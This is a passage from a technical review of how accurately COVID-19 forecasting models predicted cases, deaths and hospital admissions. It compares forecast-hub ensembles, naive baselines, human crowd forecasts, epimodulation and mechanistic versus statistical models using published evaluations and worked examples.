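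Much of this disagreement comes from the measures. Colonna and colleagues divided each outcome by its forecast and measured accuracy by the geometric mean of these ratios. A forecaster who predicts half the actual number one week and double the next gets a perfect mean of 1. The baseline lags behind every wave, so it is too low on the way up and too high on the way down, and over a whole year these errors largely cancel. The baseline was relatively imprecise on their separate measure of spread. Its good calibration is more meaningful than its accuracy score, because its intervals came from observed past changes.

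The spread of the ratios is more useful to a planner. For half of the models, the typical spread was a factor of 1.93 or less. If a model had a spread of 1.93 and its errors roughly followed a bell curve on the log scale, about a third of outcomes would fall below 0.52 or above 1.93 times the forecast, even after correcting for any average bias.

The hub's ensemble failed the calibration test in 12 of 49 states, when two or three failures would be expected by chance. An alternative ensemble, which gave more weight to well-calibrated models, failed in none. But Colonna and colleagues set its weights using the same 2021 outcomes they tested it on, so this result doesn't show how well it would have worked in real time.

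### Why deaths were comparatively predictable

Deaths follow reported cases, so case counts can help predict them. Suppose a region reports 10,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 cases in four successive weeks, and 2% of these people die two weeks after their test. Deaths were 200 in each of the last two weeks, so extrapolating from deaths alone predicts another 200 a week, while the case counts imply about 300 next week and 400 the week after.

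Of the 28 models in the hub's evaluation, only the two naive models, the ensemble and PSI-DRAFT did not take case counts as a direct input. PSI-DRAFT had a relative WIS of 1.51, though its narrow intervals may have hurt its score more than the lack of case counts did. Gibson and colleagues' test of UMass-MechBayes is better evidence that case counts help, since leaving them out raised that model's error by about a third.

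A regression can use earlier cases as easily as an epidemic model can, which may be partly why good regressions came fairly close to good epidemic models. For forecasts three and four weeks ahead, however, many of the people who will die have not yet tested positive, so the forecaster must also predict cases. This difficulty and changes in the ratio of deaths to cases probably both made forecasts lag as waves rose and fell.

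Results from Europe fit this explanation. In Germany and Poland, Bracher and colleagues found that several models beat the baseline up to four weeks ahead for deaths, but only at shorter horizons for cases. In Slovenia in 2021, the model in *Extended compartmental model for modeling COVID-19 epidemic in Slovenia* forecast weekly deaths fairly well even four weeks ahead, but its case forecasts were less accurate at the start of a wave and near the peak.

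## Why were cases harder to forecast than deaths?

Deaths follow reported cases, so forecasters have about two weeks' notice of a turn in deaths but no comparable warning of a turn in cases. Suppose cases have been growing by 30% a week and start to fall by 20% a week on the day of the forecast. Extending the old trend for four weeks gives 2.86 times the current number of cases, but the actual number is 0.41 times the current one, so the forecast is seven times too high. If deaths follow cases by two weeks, deaths in the fourth week depend on cases in the second, and the same mistake makes the forecast of deaths only 2.6 times too high.

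The US hub's forecasts show this difference. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who included the hub's leaders, compared the state-level forecasts of cases and deaths from the hub's ensemble. One week ahead, the 95% intervals contained about 90% of outcomes for both. Four weeks ahead, they still contained 88% for deaths but fewer than 80% for cases. As the horizon lengthened, the ensemble's advantage over the naive baseline grew from 33% to 47% for deaths but shrank for cases.

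Coverage was at times worse than these averages. For cases and hospital admissions, it sometimes stayed below 50% for weeks, while coverage for deaths never did.

### How many teams beat the baseline

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) is the largest evaluation of case forecasts. It covers about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made from 28 July 2020 to 21 December 2021, one to four weeks ahead. About 97% of these were for counties. The evaluation excludes another 43 teams because their forecasts covered too few weeks or places, or left out some of the required quantiles.

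In forecasting cases, only seven of 22 teams (a third) beat the naive baseline for the states, and 11 (about half) did for the country as a whole. For deaths, 18 of 28 models had beaten the baseline. The paper's abstract says that "most" case forecasts outperformed the baseline, but its discussion section says that few teams did so, which fits the results better.

Six models beat it both nationally and in the states: the hub's ensemble, LANL-GrowthRate, USC-SI_kJalpha, Microsoft-DeepSTIA, Columbia University's CU-select and LNQ-ens1. LNQ-ens1 had the best scores on most measures. It combined three machine-learning models, and its team set their weights by hand every week after looking at the previous week's results. The team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so the model was never tested on Delta or Omicron.

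Most teams were badly overconfident. LNQ-ens1 was the only model whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of the outcomes at every level: county, state and national. The lowest coverage for any model's 95% intervals was 23%. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of the outcomes.

Most models also did better relative to the baseline in large places than in small ones. The smallest fifth of counties had fewer than 8,908 people each, and in a county that small, one nursing home outbreak can double the weekly count.

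Faulty data do not explain the poor results. Health authorities later revised at least one day's count in 17% of the weeks in the state data, and about 3% of the weeks contained an outlier. Lopez and colleagues' main findings hardly changed when they left out the revised weeks or, in a separate check, the outliers.

### Rising and falling waves

Lopez and colleagues also sorted each state's weeks by epidemic phase. They called a week "increasing" if the reproduction number had at least a 90% probability of being above 1, and "decreasing" if it had at least a 90% probability of being below 1. Weeks between a rise and a fall were peaks, and weeks between a fall and a rise were nadirs. They compared each team's WIS in each phase with the baseline's average WIS over all phases, after adjusting for the number of cases.

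Most models did better than that average at peaks and nadirs, and worse while cases were rising or falling. This is partly because rising and falling weeks are harder for every model to forecast, including the baseline. But the baseline also beat most teams within those phases, even though it always predicts no change. Its prediction intervals were wider, so its score was penalized less when cases changed quickly. The hub's ensemble and LNQ-ens1 did better than the baseline in every phase.

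Coverage was worst when waves were growing. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, the 95% intervals contained less than half of the observed values. In November 2020, this was true even of the ensemble's one-week forecasts for the states.

The researchers also checked whether forecasts had the right direction. They counted a forecast as predicting a rise if its whole 50% interval was above the latest count, which means the team gave a rise at least a 75% chance. Teams made such forecasts most often for weeks at the peak, and less often for weeks when cases were increasing. Many also predicted further declines for weeks when the decline had already ended. Overall, the most common forecast was stable cases or an uncertain direction. One would expect this pattern if most models responded to trends late and then continued them for too long.

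### Why the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts

CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020), a web page from 25 November, already warned that more case counts than expected had recently fallen outside the prediction intervals. It predicted 1.1 to 2.5 million cases for the week ending 19 December.

In January 2021 the forecasts missed a turn in the other direction, a steep fall in cases. The ensemble predicted 1.3 to 2.4 million cases for the week ending 6 February, and *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2021) describes the outlook as stable or uncertain in every state and territory. According to Lopez and colleagues, only the prediction intervals for one-week forecasts from that time contained the reported national number.

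In August 2021, during the Delta wave, the forecast range for four weeks ahead was 350,000 to 1.8 million cases. The U.S. Department of Health & Human Services' *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2021) warned that even such wide intervals might be too narrow.

The hub then shortened its official case forecasts, to two weeks on 6 September and to one week by 27 September. Reich and colleagues explain that, as an informal rule, they considered a forecast too unreliable to publish if the coverage of its 95% intervals had ever stayed below 50% for more than three weeks in a row. They chose this rule after looking at the results, so it isn't an independent test. But the rule is lenient, and nearly all the forecasts they dropped failed it. They also warn that forecasts three or four weeks ahead can be accurate for months and then fail for weeks.

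Even the shorter forecasts failed when Omicron spread. In mid-December 2021, WHEC's *CDC predicts up to 1.3 million new COVID cases by Christmas* reported that the CDC's weekly forecast ranged from about 620,000 to 1.3 million cases. In the last days of the month, CNN's *January will be a really really hard month* reported an average of 237,061 cases a day, or about 1.66 million a week. The week CNN averaged ended slightly after Christmas, so the comparison is not exact. By 5 January, the average had reached 586,391 a day, or more than 4 million a week, according to CDC (2022).

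The last ensemble forecasts that the CDC posted in December had the worst WIS of the whole period. In most places, the reported number of cases fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon. Lopez and colleagues say that the CDC stopped posting case forecasts that month because coverage had repeatedly been low. In January, the U.S. Department of Health & Human Services' *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022) announced that the CDC would keep collecting the forecasts but would not summarize them until their performance had improved for a sustained period.

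CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* (2023) dates the end of the case forecasts to February 2022. Besides low reliability, it cites changing testing practices and the unknown share of cases captured in the data. The December decision was probably a pause that became permanent. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub kept producing an ensemble for cases until 20 February 2023.

### Two-thirds of the models lost to "no change"

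Chharia and colleagues found an even less favourable result when they compared 51 models from the hub on their four-week forecasts of national cases from July 2020 to January 2022. About two-thirds did worse than repeating the latest count, and about a third did worse than extending a straight line through the previous two weeks. Both of these simple forecasts were themselves poor, with a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 48% for repeating the latest count and 54% for the straight line.

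The table shows how much the results varied between periods.

| Period | MAPE of "no change" | MAPE of the best model | Models that beat both simple forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July to 31 August 2020 | 31% | 14% | 4 |
| 1 September 2020 to 14 February 2021 | 37% | 5% | 13 |
| 15 February to 26 July 2021 | 74% | 32% | 32 |
| 27 July 2021 to 17 January 2022 | 47% | 28% | 17 |

Some of these percentage errors are hard to interpret because a forecast of no change has a larger percentage error when cases fall than when they rise by the same amount. If cases fall from 100,000 to 40,000, the forecast is 150% too high, but if they rise from 40,000 to 100,000, it is only 60% too low. Cases fell for much of the third period, which probably explains part of the 74% error.

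Chharia and colleagues also conclude that errors grew during the pandemic. Among the models that beat the simple forecasts, the average error of epidemic models rose from 31% in the first period to 92% in the fourth. But for machine-learning models, it rose from 32% to 63% and then fell to 44%. A few extremely inaccurate forecasts can also greatly raise an average percentage error. For models that combine an epidemic model with machine learning, the average was 1,421% in the third period and 55% in the fourth.

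The test covers only national counts, so it follows a single epidemic curve that changes direction only a few times. Forecasts made in successive weeks mostly cover the same turning points, so one lucky or unlucky forecast can change a model's rank. But Lopez and colleagues found that most models do better against the baseline in larger places, so using national counts should have helped the models.

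A more serious problem is that the models did not forecast the same weeks. A model needed to cover only a quarter of the dates in a period. IQVIA_ACOE-STAN appeared to be the most accurate, with an error of 5%, compared with 31% for the next best model. But it stopped submitting forecasts after the second period, and cases never changed direction during the weeks it covered, so its low error does not show how well it would forecast turning points. A fair test would compare it with the simple forecasts for the same weeks.

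The studies by Chharia and colleagues and Lopez and colleagues differ in how many models beat the baseline nationally, but they also measured different things. Chharia and colleagues scored only the central forecast four weeks ahead. Lopez and colleagues averaged over one to four weeks ahead, also scored the intervals, and required each team to cover at least half the weeks. Their evaluation is the better guide to how the models ranked. Both studies support the conclusion that many teams' case forecasts were no better than repeating the latest count.

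Chharia and colleagues still think that the models can predict the peak and decline of a wave that has begun. But Lopez and colleagues found that teams predicted a rise most often when cases were at their peak, which is hard to reconcile with that view.

### Why a slowdown may not lead to a peak

When growth slows, forecasters often can't tell from case counts whether the peak is near. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) shows why, using an SIR model with confinement added. During a lockdown, susceptible people enter confinement at a daily rate $q$, and confined people leave it at a rate $p$, for example because they have essential jobs or ignore the rules.

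While few people have been infected, the growth rate $t$ days into the lockdown is

$$g(t)=\beta\,\frac{p+q\,e^{-(p+q)t}}{p+q}-\gamma$$

As before, $\beta$ is the transmission rate, but $\gamma$ now covers deaths as well as recoveries. The fraction is the share of people who are not confined. It starts at 1 and falls towards $p/(p+q)$, so growth always slows at first. But cases peak only if

$$\frac{\beta p}{p+q}<\gamma$$

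Otherwise growth settles at a lower positive rate and continues until the virus runs out of susceptible people. If there is a peak, it comes at

$$t_{\max}=\frac{1}{p+q}\ln\!\left(\frac{\beta q}{\gamma(p+q)-\beta p}\right)$$

The difference $\gamma(p+q)-\beta p$ is close to zero near the threshold, so a tiny change in $p$ can move the peak by weeks or remove it.

The next table applies the formula to two lockdowns that start with 1,000 active cases. Both have $\beta=0.425$ and $\gamma=0.021$. The leaky lockdown has $p=0.007$ and $q=0.062$, the values Castro and colleagues used in a simulation. The tighter one is an invented example with $p=0.002$ and $q=0.0595$.

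| Day of lockdown | Active cases, leaky lockdown | Active cases, tighter lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| 12 | 29,400 | 30,100 |
| 18 | 76,300 | 77,200 |
| 32 | 280,000 | 250,000 |
| 46 | 556,000 | 388,000 |
| 78 | 1,386,000 | 433,000 |

On day 18 the two epidemics are almost the same size and are both growing by about 13% a day, down from about 40% at the start. With ordinary noise in the counts, nobody could tell them apart. Two weeks later they still differ by only 12%. But cases peak on about day 66 under the tighter lockdown and keep growing under the leaky one.

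Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, 18 days after schools had closed. The curve fitted the past well, but its 95% range for the future included both a levelling-off and continued exponential growth, and the model gave only a 26% chance of any peak. Cases peaked around 18 April. The forecast assumed that the earlier measures would continue, but Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the peak doesn't prove the 26% estimate wrong.

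The end of the wave was also hard to predict, even after the peak. With data up to 9 May, the forecast dates for active cases to fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

The researchers simulated an epidemic without any noise, fitted the model to its growth phase and still got a wide range of possible futures. They argue from this that better data would not solve the problem, which is a little too strong. The simulated epidemic had no peak, and the fit gave a peak only a 3% chance, so clean data did help to predict whether the epidemic would peak. The fitting method also allowed for noise that wasn't there, which widened the range. In a real epidemic the data are never this clean, and lockdown rules and people's behaviour keep changing.

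The same difficulty affects every method fitted to recent counts. A forecast that assumes a constant growth rate misses the peak, while an S-shaped curve predicts a peak even for the leaky lockdown. A mechanistic model can represent both outcomes, but it needs values for $p$ and $q$ that can't be estimated from the early data. Recent counts are even less informative at the start of a wave, because a new variant barely affects total cases until it is common.

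Data other than case counts can help forecast the start of a wave. Reich and colleagues note that Karlen-pypm, which included data on variants, predicted several upswings in cases fairly accurately. But it then often forecast far too many cases near the peak.

### Human forecasters

People can read about a new lockdown before it affects the counts, so they might predict a change in trend sooner than a model does. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, using the web app that had supplied one of the entries in the German and Polish hub. From October 2020 to March 2021, participants saw the past counts and entered a median and a range for each of the next four weeks. The researchers averaged these forecasts and submitted the result to the hub in real time.

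They compared this crowd forecast with two models of their own and with an ensemble of all the other teams' models. One of their models was the EpiNow2 renewal model, fitted separately to cases and to deaths. The other calculated deaths from earlier cases. The table shows the WIS for two-week forecasts, divided by the ensemble's WIS.

| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
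| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Deaths calculated from earlier cases | – | 1.22 |
| Ensemble of the other teams | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At every horizon, the crowd forecast cases better than the ensemble did, but deaths worse. People may be better at judging how a new rule will affect a trend than at working out how many deaths will follow from a given number of cases. Case counts also help in forecasting deaths. The renewal model did not use them for its death forecasts, and its error was almost 50% higher than that of the model that did.

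When German cases stopped rising in November 2020, every forecast was too high, whether it came from the crowd of human forecasters or from a model. The human forecasters adjusted fastest, possibly because they knew about the partial lockdown and the stricter testing criteria introduced that month.

The 90% prediction intervals for cases were also far too narrow. They contained 55% of the outcomes two weeks ahead and only 38% four weeks ahead. The forecasts still did well on the weighted interval score (WIS) because their central estimates were good.

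Thirty-two people contributed to the crowd forecasts, but a typical forecast combined the answers of only six. Most participants dropped out after one round, and the only two who took part every week were study authors. The results may therefore reflect the skill of a few specialists more than the wisdom of crowds. Still, adding the crowd forecast and the renewal model to the hub's ensemble improved its two-week case forecasts by about 10%.

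A follow-up in the United Kingdom from May to August 2021 did not clearly repeat the human forecasters' advantage on cases. According to *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, the human forecasts were about as good as the European hub's ensemble for both cases and deaths, though the result depended on details of the scoring. Some participants forecast the reproduction number instead, and EpiNow2 converted their answers into cases and deaths. This worked about as well as direct forecasting for cases, but less well for deaths.

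### Epimodulation

A more recent remedy corrects a statistical forecast after the model has produced it. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, call their method epimodulation. It imitates the loss of susceptible people in an SIR model by multiplying each forecast $\hat y_{t+k}$ by a factor that shrinks as the forecast counts add up:

$$\tilde y_{t+k}=\hat y_{t+k}\,\exp\!\left(-\theta\sum_{i=t}^{t+k}\hat y_i\right)$$

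Suppose a regression predicts growth of 30% a week and $\theta$ is 0.0001.

| Week | Original forecast | Sum so far | Factor | Adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 905 |
| 2 | 1,300 | 2,300 | 0.79 | 1,033 |
| 3 | 1,690 | 3,990 | 0.67 | 1,134 |
| 4 | 2,197 | 6,187 | 0.54 | 1,183 |

The adjusted forecast is almost flat by week 4 and will soon fall. The program tries different values of $\theta$ on past forecasts and keeps the one that gives the smallest squared error. The sum includes only forecast counts, so the method doesn't track how many people are immune. Gibson and colleagues describe the method as a bias correction, drawing on epidemiology, for models that tend to overshoot at the peak.

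They tested it on hospital admissions rather than cases. On US data from October 2020 to September 2023, it reduced the mean absolute error of three statistical models by 8% to 12.5%, and by 19% to 23% during the first Omicron wave, from January to March 2022. Most of the benefit came at longer horizons. Four weeks ahead, the error fell by 11% to 15%. One week ahead, it fell by 4% and 6% for two of the models and rose by 2% for the third. They also applied the method to the hub ensemble's forecasts from June 2021 to May 2023, which improved by about 5% overall and 10% in the weeks around peaks.

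These are useful gains for a single extra parameter, but Gibson and colleagues calculated them after the fact. Forecasting cases would be a harder test, because case counts can help to forecast admissions, much as they help to forecast deaths. The method also needs data from an earlier slowdown. In a simulated epidemic, $\theta$ stayed at zero until the first wave began to slow, so the adjustment had no effect when a new disease was first spreading.

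Epimodulation multiplies a forecast by a factor that is never above 1, so it can only lower the forecast. It may reduce overshooting at a peak, but it would not have corrected the ensemble's large underestimate of the wave after which the CDC withdrew its case forecasts.

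## Does the type of model explain its accuracy?

The type of model seems to explain very little of the accuracy of forecasts one to four weeks ahead. Researchers have tested this by running several models on the same data, by adjusting forecast hub scores for the difficulty of each forecast, and by simulating epidemics. Statistical models did better in some tests and mechanistic models in others, and the differences were mostly small. Some evidence suggests that mechanistic models do better at forecasting more than a month ahead.

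### Why rankings of teams can't settle it

The best models in a ranking are often of different types. *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts* found that two models, the autoregression COVID NearTerm and the compartmental model LEMMA, consistently beat the ensemble after adjusting for how often each took part. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* lists an autoregression, a machine-learning model and a renewal-equation model among the top individual entries in the current US hub, which collects forecasts of hospital admissions.

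But a ranking compares teams, and a team's score depends on much more than its type of model. Teams also chose which places and weeks to forecast. For example, Sherratt and colleagues compared case forecasts from 23 models with the ensemble's over the European hub's first year. Full coverage of all 32 countries at all four horizons would have given them 2,944 combinations of model, country and horizon to score, but they had 886, or 30%.

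Teams also changed their models. IHME's entry in the US hub began as a fitted curve and became a transmission model, so its average score can't be attributed to either type alone. Some teams were also more careful than others. The UMass-MechBayes team manually spread backlogs of old deaths over earlier days, which would improve a regression as well.

Differences in skill between teams are the hardest problem, because collecting more forecasts from each team doesn't remove them. Suppose a hub has ten teams using each type of model, and a team's score typically differs from the average for its type by 30%. Even if both types are equally good, their average scores will typically differ by about 13%, since $0.3\sqrt{1/10+1/10}\approx0.13$.

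### Five models run by one team

Banholzer and colleagues removed differences between teams by running every model themselves. They forecast daily cases in Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and New York from March 2020 to March 2021. Every Sunday, they fitted each model to the previous eight weeks and forecast the next two.

Their two mechanistic models were the renewal-equation programs EpiEstim and EpiNow2. The three statistical models all used the logarithm of cases:

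- SARIMA is an autoregression. It compares each day with the same weekday a week earlier and forecasts that difference from the previous day's difference and recent errors.
- Prophet, a widely used open-source program, fits a straight trend that can bend on certain dates and adds a weekday pattern.
- The Gaussian process treats the counts as a smooth random curve, in which days close together have similar values.

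In the version of the Gaussian process that they compared with the other models, the correlation between short-term movements $d$ days apart is

$$e^{-d^2/(2\times 7^2)}$$

This is 0.61 after one week and 0.14 after two. The model therefore predicts that most of a recent surge will fade within two weeks, while a separate, slower component continues the longer trend.

The researchers summed the daily forecasts by week and scored them on the log scale with the continuous ranked probability score, which the weighted interval score (WIS) approximates. The Gaussian process had the best average score at both horizons and in all six states, and Prophet had the worst, so statistical models ranked both first and last. SARIMA and the two renewal programs had similar scores in between. Two weeks ahead, the Gaussian process was not significantly better than either SARIMA or EpiEstim.

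The Gaussian process did especially well when cases were declining, because it predicted peaks earlier than the other models. A likely reason is its statistical assumption that surges fade, which is consistent with its tendency to forecast too few cases overall. The assumption is useful near a peak, but it isn't based on data about immunity or behaviour.

The width of the prediction intervals did not depend on the type of model either. EpiEstim, SARIMA and Prophet produced intervals that were too narrow. EpiNow2 and the Gaussian process had good coverage, but EpiNow2's two-week intervals were by far the widest.

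Banholzer and colleagues also tested how well the models warned of "hotspots", weeks in which cases rose by at least 25%. They measured the chance that a model gives a higher hotspot probability to a randomly chosen hotspot week than to a randomly chosen other week. All three statistical models did better than the renewal programs overall, and Prophet did best. Prophet's trend can bend sharply, which probably helped it catch sudden rises but also caused some of the large errors that made its average score so poor. Excluding weeks with few cases left roughly 200 state-weeks, of which about 50 were hotspots. Many of these must have belonged to the same few waves, so they provide less evidence than 50 independent hotspots would.

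The study has other limits. The researchers used case data as of January 2022, after many corrections, so they did not test any model on the faulty counts that forecasters saw at the time. They also tried several settings for each model and kept whichever scored best on the same data, although the settings made little difference.

The two renewal programs do not represent all mechanistic models. Both estimate a recent reproduction number and project it forward, which is nearly the same as extending a growth rate. Neither had any information about vaccination, variants or new restrictions. The study is good evidence that a renewal equation alone does not improve a two-week case forecast, but it did not test whether a model with information about the causes of a change would do better.

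### Adjusting the European scores for difficulty

The European hub includes far more models. Each week, teams could submit forecasts for any of 256 targets (cases and deaths in 32 countries, one to four weeks ahead) until two days after that week's data were complete. The hub combined the forecasts into an ensemble by taking their mean. It switched to the median on 26 July 2021 because a few outlying forecasts had made the mean's intervals extremely wide.

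In the hub's first year, the ensemble had a better relative WIS than individual models in 83% of comparisons for cases and 91% for deaths. As in the United States, its performance worsened at longer horizons for cases but stayed stable for deaths. Sherratt and colleagues concluded that users should trust the forecasts for deaths more than those for cases beyond two weeks. They did not test whether one type of model was better than another.

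*The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy*, a 2025 study by many of the same people, examines how model structure affects accuracy. It covers 181,851 predictions of cases and deaths from 47 models between March 2021 and March 2023. The researchers classified the models as agent-based, mechanistic, semi-mechanistic, statistical or other, and scored the predictions using the WIS on the log scale.

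The unadjusted scores differed between types, but this could happen even if all types were equally good, because a type gets a better average if its teams mostly forecast easy weeks. Relative WIS deals with this problem by comparing models on the forecasts they share. The researchers instead used a regression that estimates the difficulty of each forecast from several features at once. In outline, the score of a forecast is

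$$s=\mu+a_{\text{type}}+b_{\text{scope}}+f(\text{situation})+g(\text{country, time})+h(\text{horizon})+u_{\text{model}}+\varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is an overall average, $a$ is the effect of the model's type, and the scope effect $b$ is the difference between models built for one country and models that cover several. The functions $f$, $g$ and $h$ describe how the difficulty of the forecast depends on the state of the epidemic, the country and date, and the horizon. They can be curved, so difficulty doesn't have to rise in a straight line. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is random error.

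The term $u_{\text{model}}$ gives each model its own offset for being better or worse than others of its type. Without these offsets, the regression would treat thousands of forecasts from one good team as thousands of independent pieces of evidence that the team's type of model is accurate.

*Relating forecast performance to methodology*, an early draft of the analysis by Sherratt, Grah and colleagues, shows the effect of the offsets. It covers 39 models and only deaths. With the offsets, there was no clear difference between single-country and multi-country models. Without them, single-country models seemed better (p = 0.02), but the p-value rose to 0.39 when the researchers left out forecasts around anomalous counts, about 11% of the total.

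The 2025 study found little systematic difference between types after adjustment. Models built for a single country did slightly better than the rest, but the evidence for this was weak. Much of the variation between individual models remained unexplained. In the early draft, for example, the best mechanistic models beat the hub's ensemble, while the worst had scores about three times as bad, a wider range than for the other types.

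The types could still differ somewhat in accuracy despite the finding of "little difference." The 47 models fall into five classes, with fewer than ten per class on average, so a real advantage of 10% could easily go undetected. The regression also estimates only one average effect per type, so if mechanistic models were better at peaks and worse at other times, the two differences could cancel out. The researchers say their adjustment was probably incomplete in this respect.

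### Does mixing types help an ensemble?

Even if no type of model is better on its own, combining different types could help. If a regression and an epidemic model make different mistakes, some of those mistakes will cancel out.

Averaging forecasts cancels more of their error when the models' errors are less correlated. Suppose four models of the same type have errors of equal typical size, with a correlation of 0.7 between any two. The typical error of their average is then 88% of a single model's. If two models come from each of two types instead, and the correlation between errors of different types is only 0.5, the typical error falls to 82%. Mixing types would cut the error by about 7% compared with using four models of the same type.

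Becker and colleagues tested whether mixing types of model improves an ensemble's accuracy, using forecasts for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France from March 2021 to March 2022. They took the median forecast of every combination of the available models and kept the combinations whose members had enough forecasts in common. They then compared combinations of a single type with combinations of two or more types. The scores covered similar ranges, and the mixed ensembles had no clear advantage, especially with more than two members. They also measured how far apart the members' forecasts were, but this did not predict the ensemble's accuracy.

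The simplest explanation is that errors are about as strongly correlated between models of different types as between models of the same type. All the models use the same counts and mostly continue the same trend, so they miss the same turning points. But there were few single-type combinations to compare, so this test could also have missed a gain of a few percent.

The number of models in an ensemble mattered more than their types. Most of the improvement came with the increase from two models to four, and with few exceptions, ensembles of four or more beat the naive baseline. Choosing models by their past accuracy didn't help much. Becker and colleagues picked the best three, five, eight or ten models of the previous four weeks, and these ensembles scored about the same as the median of all models for cases and more often worse for deaths.

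Earlier studies of weighting models by past performance have had mixed results. Becker and colleagues note that no systematic benefit was found in the German and Polish hub, while a study of the US hub found a benefit for deaths but not for cases.

### Fourteen models on simulated outbreaks

The hubs had many models but data from only one pandemic, and neighbouring countries often had their waves at the same time. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee therefore created 324 artificial outbreaks for *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (2026). They used Covasim, a program that simulates individual people, and varied how fast the disease progressed, how often it caused symptoms and how often it became severe. They combined each version of the disease with four patterns of mobility, including sudden lockdowns.

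Fourteen models then forecast the number of people in hospital 7 and 14 days ahead, at intervals of 20 days. The researchers left out times with fewer than ten patients, leaving 2,549 forecast dates. They ranked the models on each date and rescaled the ranks from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The next table shows the average WIS ranks for the four autoregressive and seven mechanistic models, along with results on real hospital data from 2020 for Sweden, France, the Czech Republic, Belgium and the United States.

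| Type | Simulated, 7 days | Simulated, 14 days | Real, 7 days | Real, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Mechanistic | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

On the simulated outbreaks, every mechanistic model ranked higher for 14-day forecasts than for 7-day forecasts, and every autoregressive model ranked lower. Béchade and colleagues think this supports the view that modelling transmission helps at longer horizons.

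Ranks are relative, so when four models get worse, others must move up. The rank of the baseline, which repeats the average of the last seven days, also improved, from 0.62 to 0.56, though it contains no information about transmission. On the real data, the mechanistic models did not improve on average, and the autoregressive models ranked better at both horizons.

Judging the models by the size of their errors gives a somewhat different result. The table shows the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) after the researchers discarded each model's worst 5% of forecasts.

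| Model | Simulated, 7 days | Simulated, 14 days | Real, 7 days | Real, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last seven days | 55% | 100% | 26% | 38% |
| Exponential regression | 17% | 39% | 22% | 49% |
| Autoregression with infections and mobility | 31% | 110% | 22% | 44% |
| SEIR model with mobility | 21% | 41% | 21% | 44% |
| SIR model with a hospital compartment, best version on real data | 37% | 57% | 18% | 31% |
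| Median of all 14 models | not given | not given | 14% | 27% |

On the simulated outbreaks, a plain exponential regression had the smallest error at both horizons, with the SEIR model close behind. The regression still ranked poorly on WIS because its intervals were sometimes far too wide. The autoregression had the best WIS rank, so it usually did well, but its two-week forecasts were occasionally very poor.

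On the real data, only one of the 13 other models beat the baseline 14 days ahead, and that model was mechanistic. However, with five countries and a forecast every 20 days, there were at most about 90 forecasts on real data per horizon. The comparison also included several versions of the same SIR model, most of which did worse than the baseline, so the winning model's result may be due to chance.

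Simulation also favours mechanistic models somewhat, because the simulated epidemics follow rules much like those the models assume. The simulated data had no reporting delays or errors. Models that used mobility had another advantage, because mobility directly controlled transmission in the simulation. When the researchers delayed the extra data, the autoregression lost more accuracy than the SEIR model did.

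Giving the SIR model the correct recovery times hardly improved its forecasts. One version used the correct average times from the simulation, while another estimated them from the hospital counts. Two weeks ahead, their average WIS ranks were 0.44 and 0.46 respectively, and the version that estimated the times had the better central forecasts.

The phase of the epidemic made a bigger difference. The autoregression with extra data did very well when transmission was high, with an average rank of 0.13, but worse when transmission was low, with a rank of 0.44. The SEIR model was the best when transmission had almost stopped, but seven models beat it when transmission was high. The type of model that performs best could therefore depend on whether a comparison is made mostly during growing waves or mostly during declines.

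### Two epidemic models in London's first wave

A model can do very well in simulations and then fail in a real epidemic. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods built on the same equations, an SEIR model with deaths and 16 age groups. One method runs random simulations of the equations and keeps those that resemble the data. The other is a physics-informed neural network, which learns from solutions of the equations and is penalized in training when its output violates them. Once trained, the network replaces the simulation, and a separate program finds the parameter values that best fit the data.

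The researchers first tested both methods on two simulated epidemics that followed these equations, with added noise. They then tested the methods on weekly deaths in London from February to July 2020, forecasting one to four weeks ahead. The table shows each method's WIS divided by the naive baseline's, and the coverage of its 90% intervals.

| Epidemic | WIS, mechanistic | WIS, neural network | Coverage, mechanistic | Coverage, neural network |
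|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, slow | 0.19 | 0.22 | 100% | 55% |
| Simulated, fast | 0.09 | 0.13 | 100% | 32% |
| London | 3.88 | 2.63 | 44% | 39% |

On the simulated epidemics, the mechanistic model and the neural network each had a WIS less than a quarter of the baseline's, and the mechanistic model did slightly better. In London, the mechanistic model's WIS was almost four times the baseline's, and the neural network's was more than two and a half times the baseline's. The baseline's 90% intervals contained 79% of the outcomes.

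The reason is that Rama and colleagues deliberately left out lockdowns, mobility and any other change in behaviour. For each forecast, the methods estimated only the delay in reporting deaths and the basic reproduction number (the reproduction number when everyone is susceptible), which had to lie between 1.3 and 3.

With these settings, an epidemic can peak only when enough people have become immune. In a simple SIR model, that means 23% of the population if the reproduction number is 1.3 and 60% if it is 2.5. In London, a lockdown and more cautious behaviour reduced transmission much sooner. The models therefore predicted that deaths would keep rising. Around the peak, their forecasts were about twice the actual number of deaths one week ahead, and four to seven times the actual number three and four weeks ahead.

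Using only the last five weeks of data reduced the neural network's errors by 5% to 16% but hardly changed the mechanistic model's. A shorter window can't fix a model that has no way to represent a fall in contacts.

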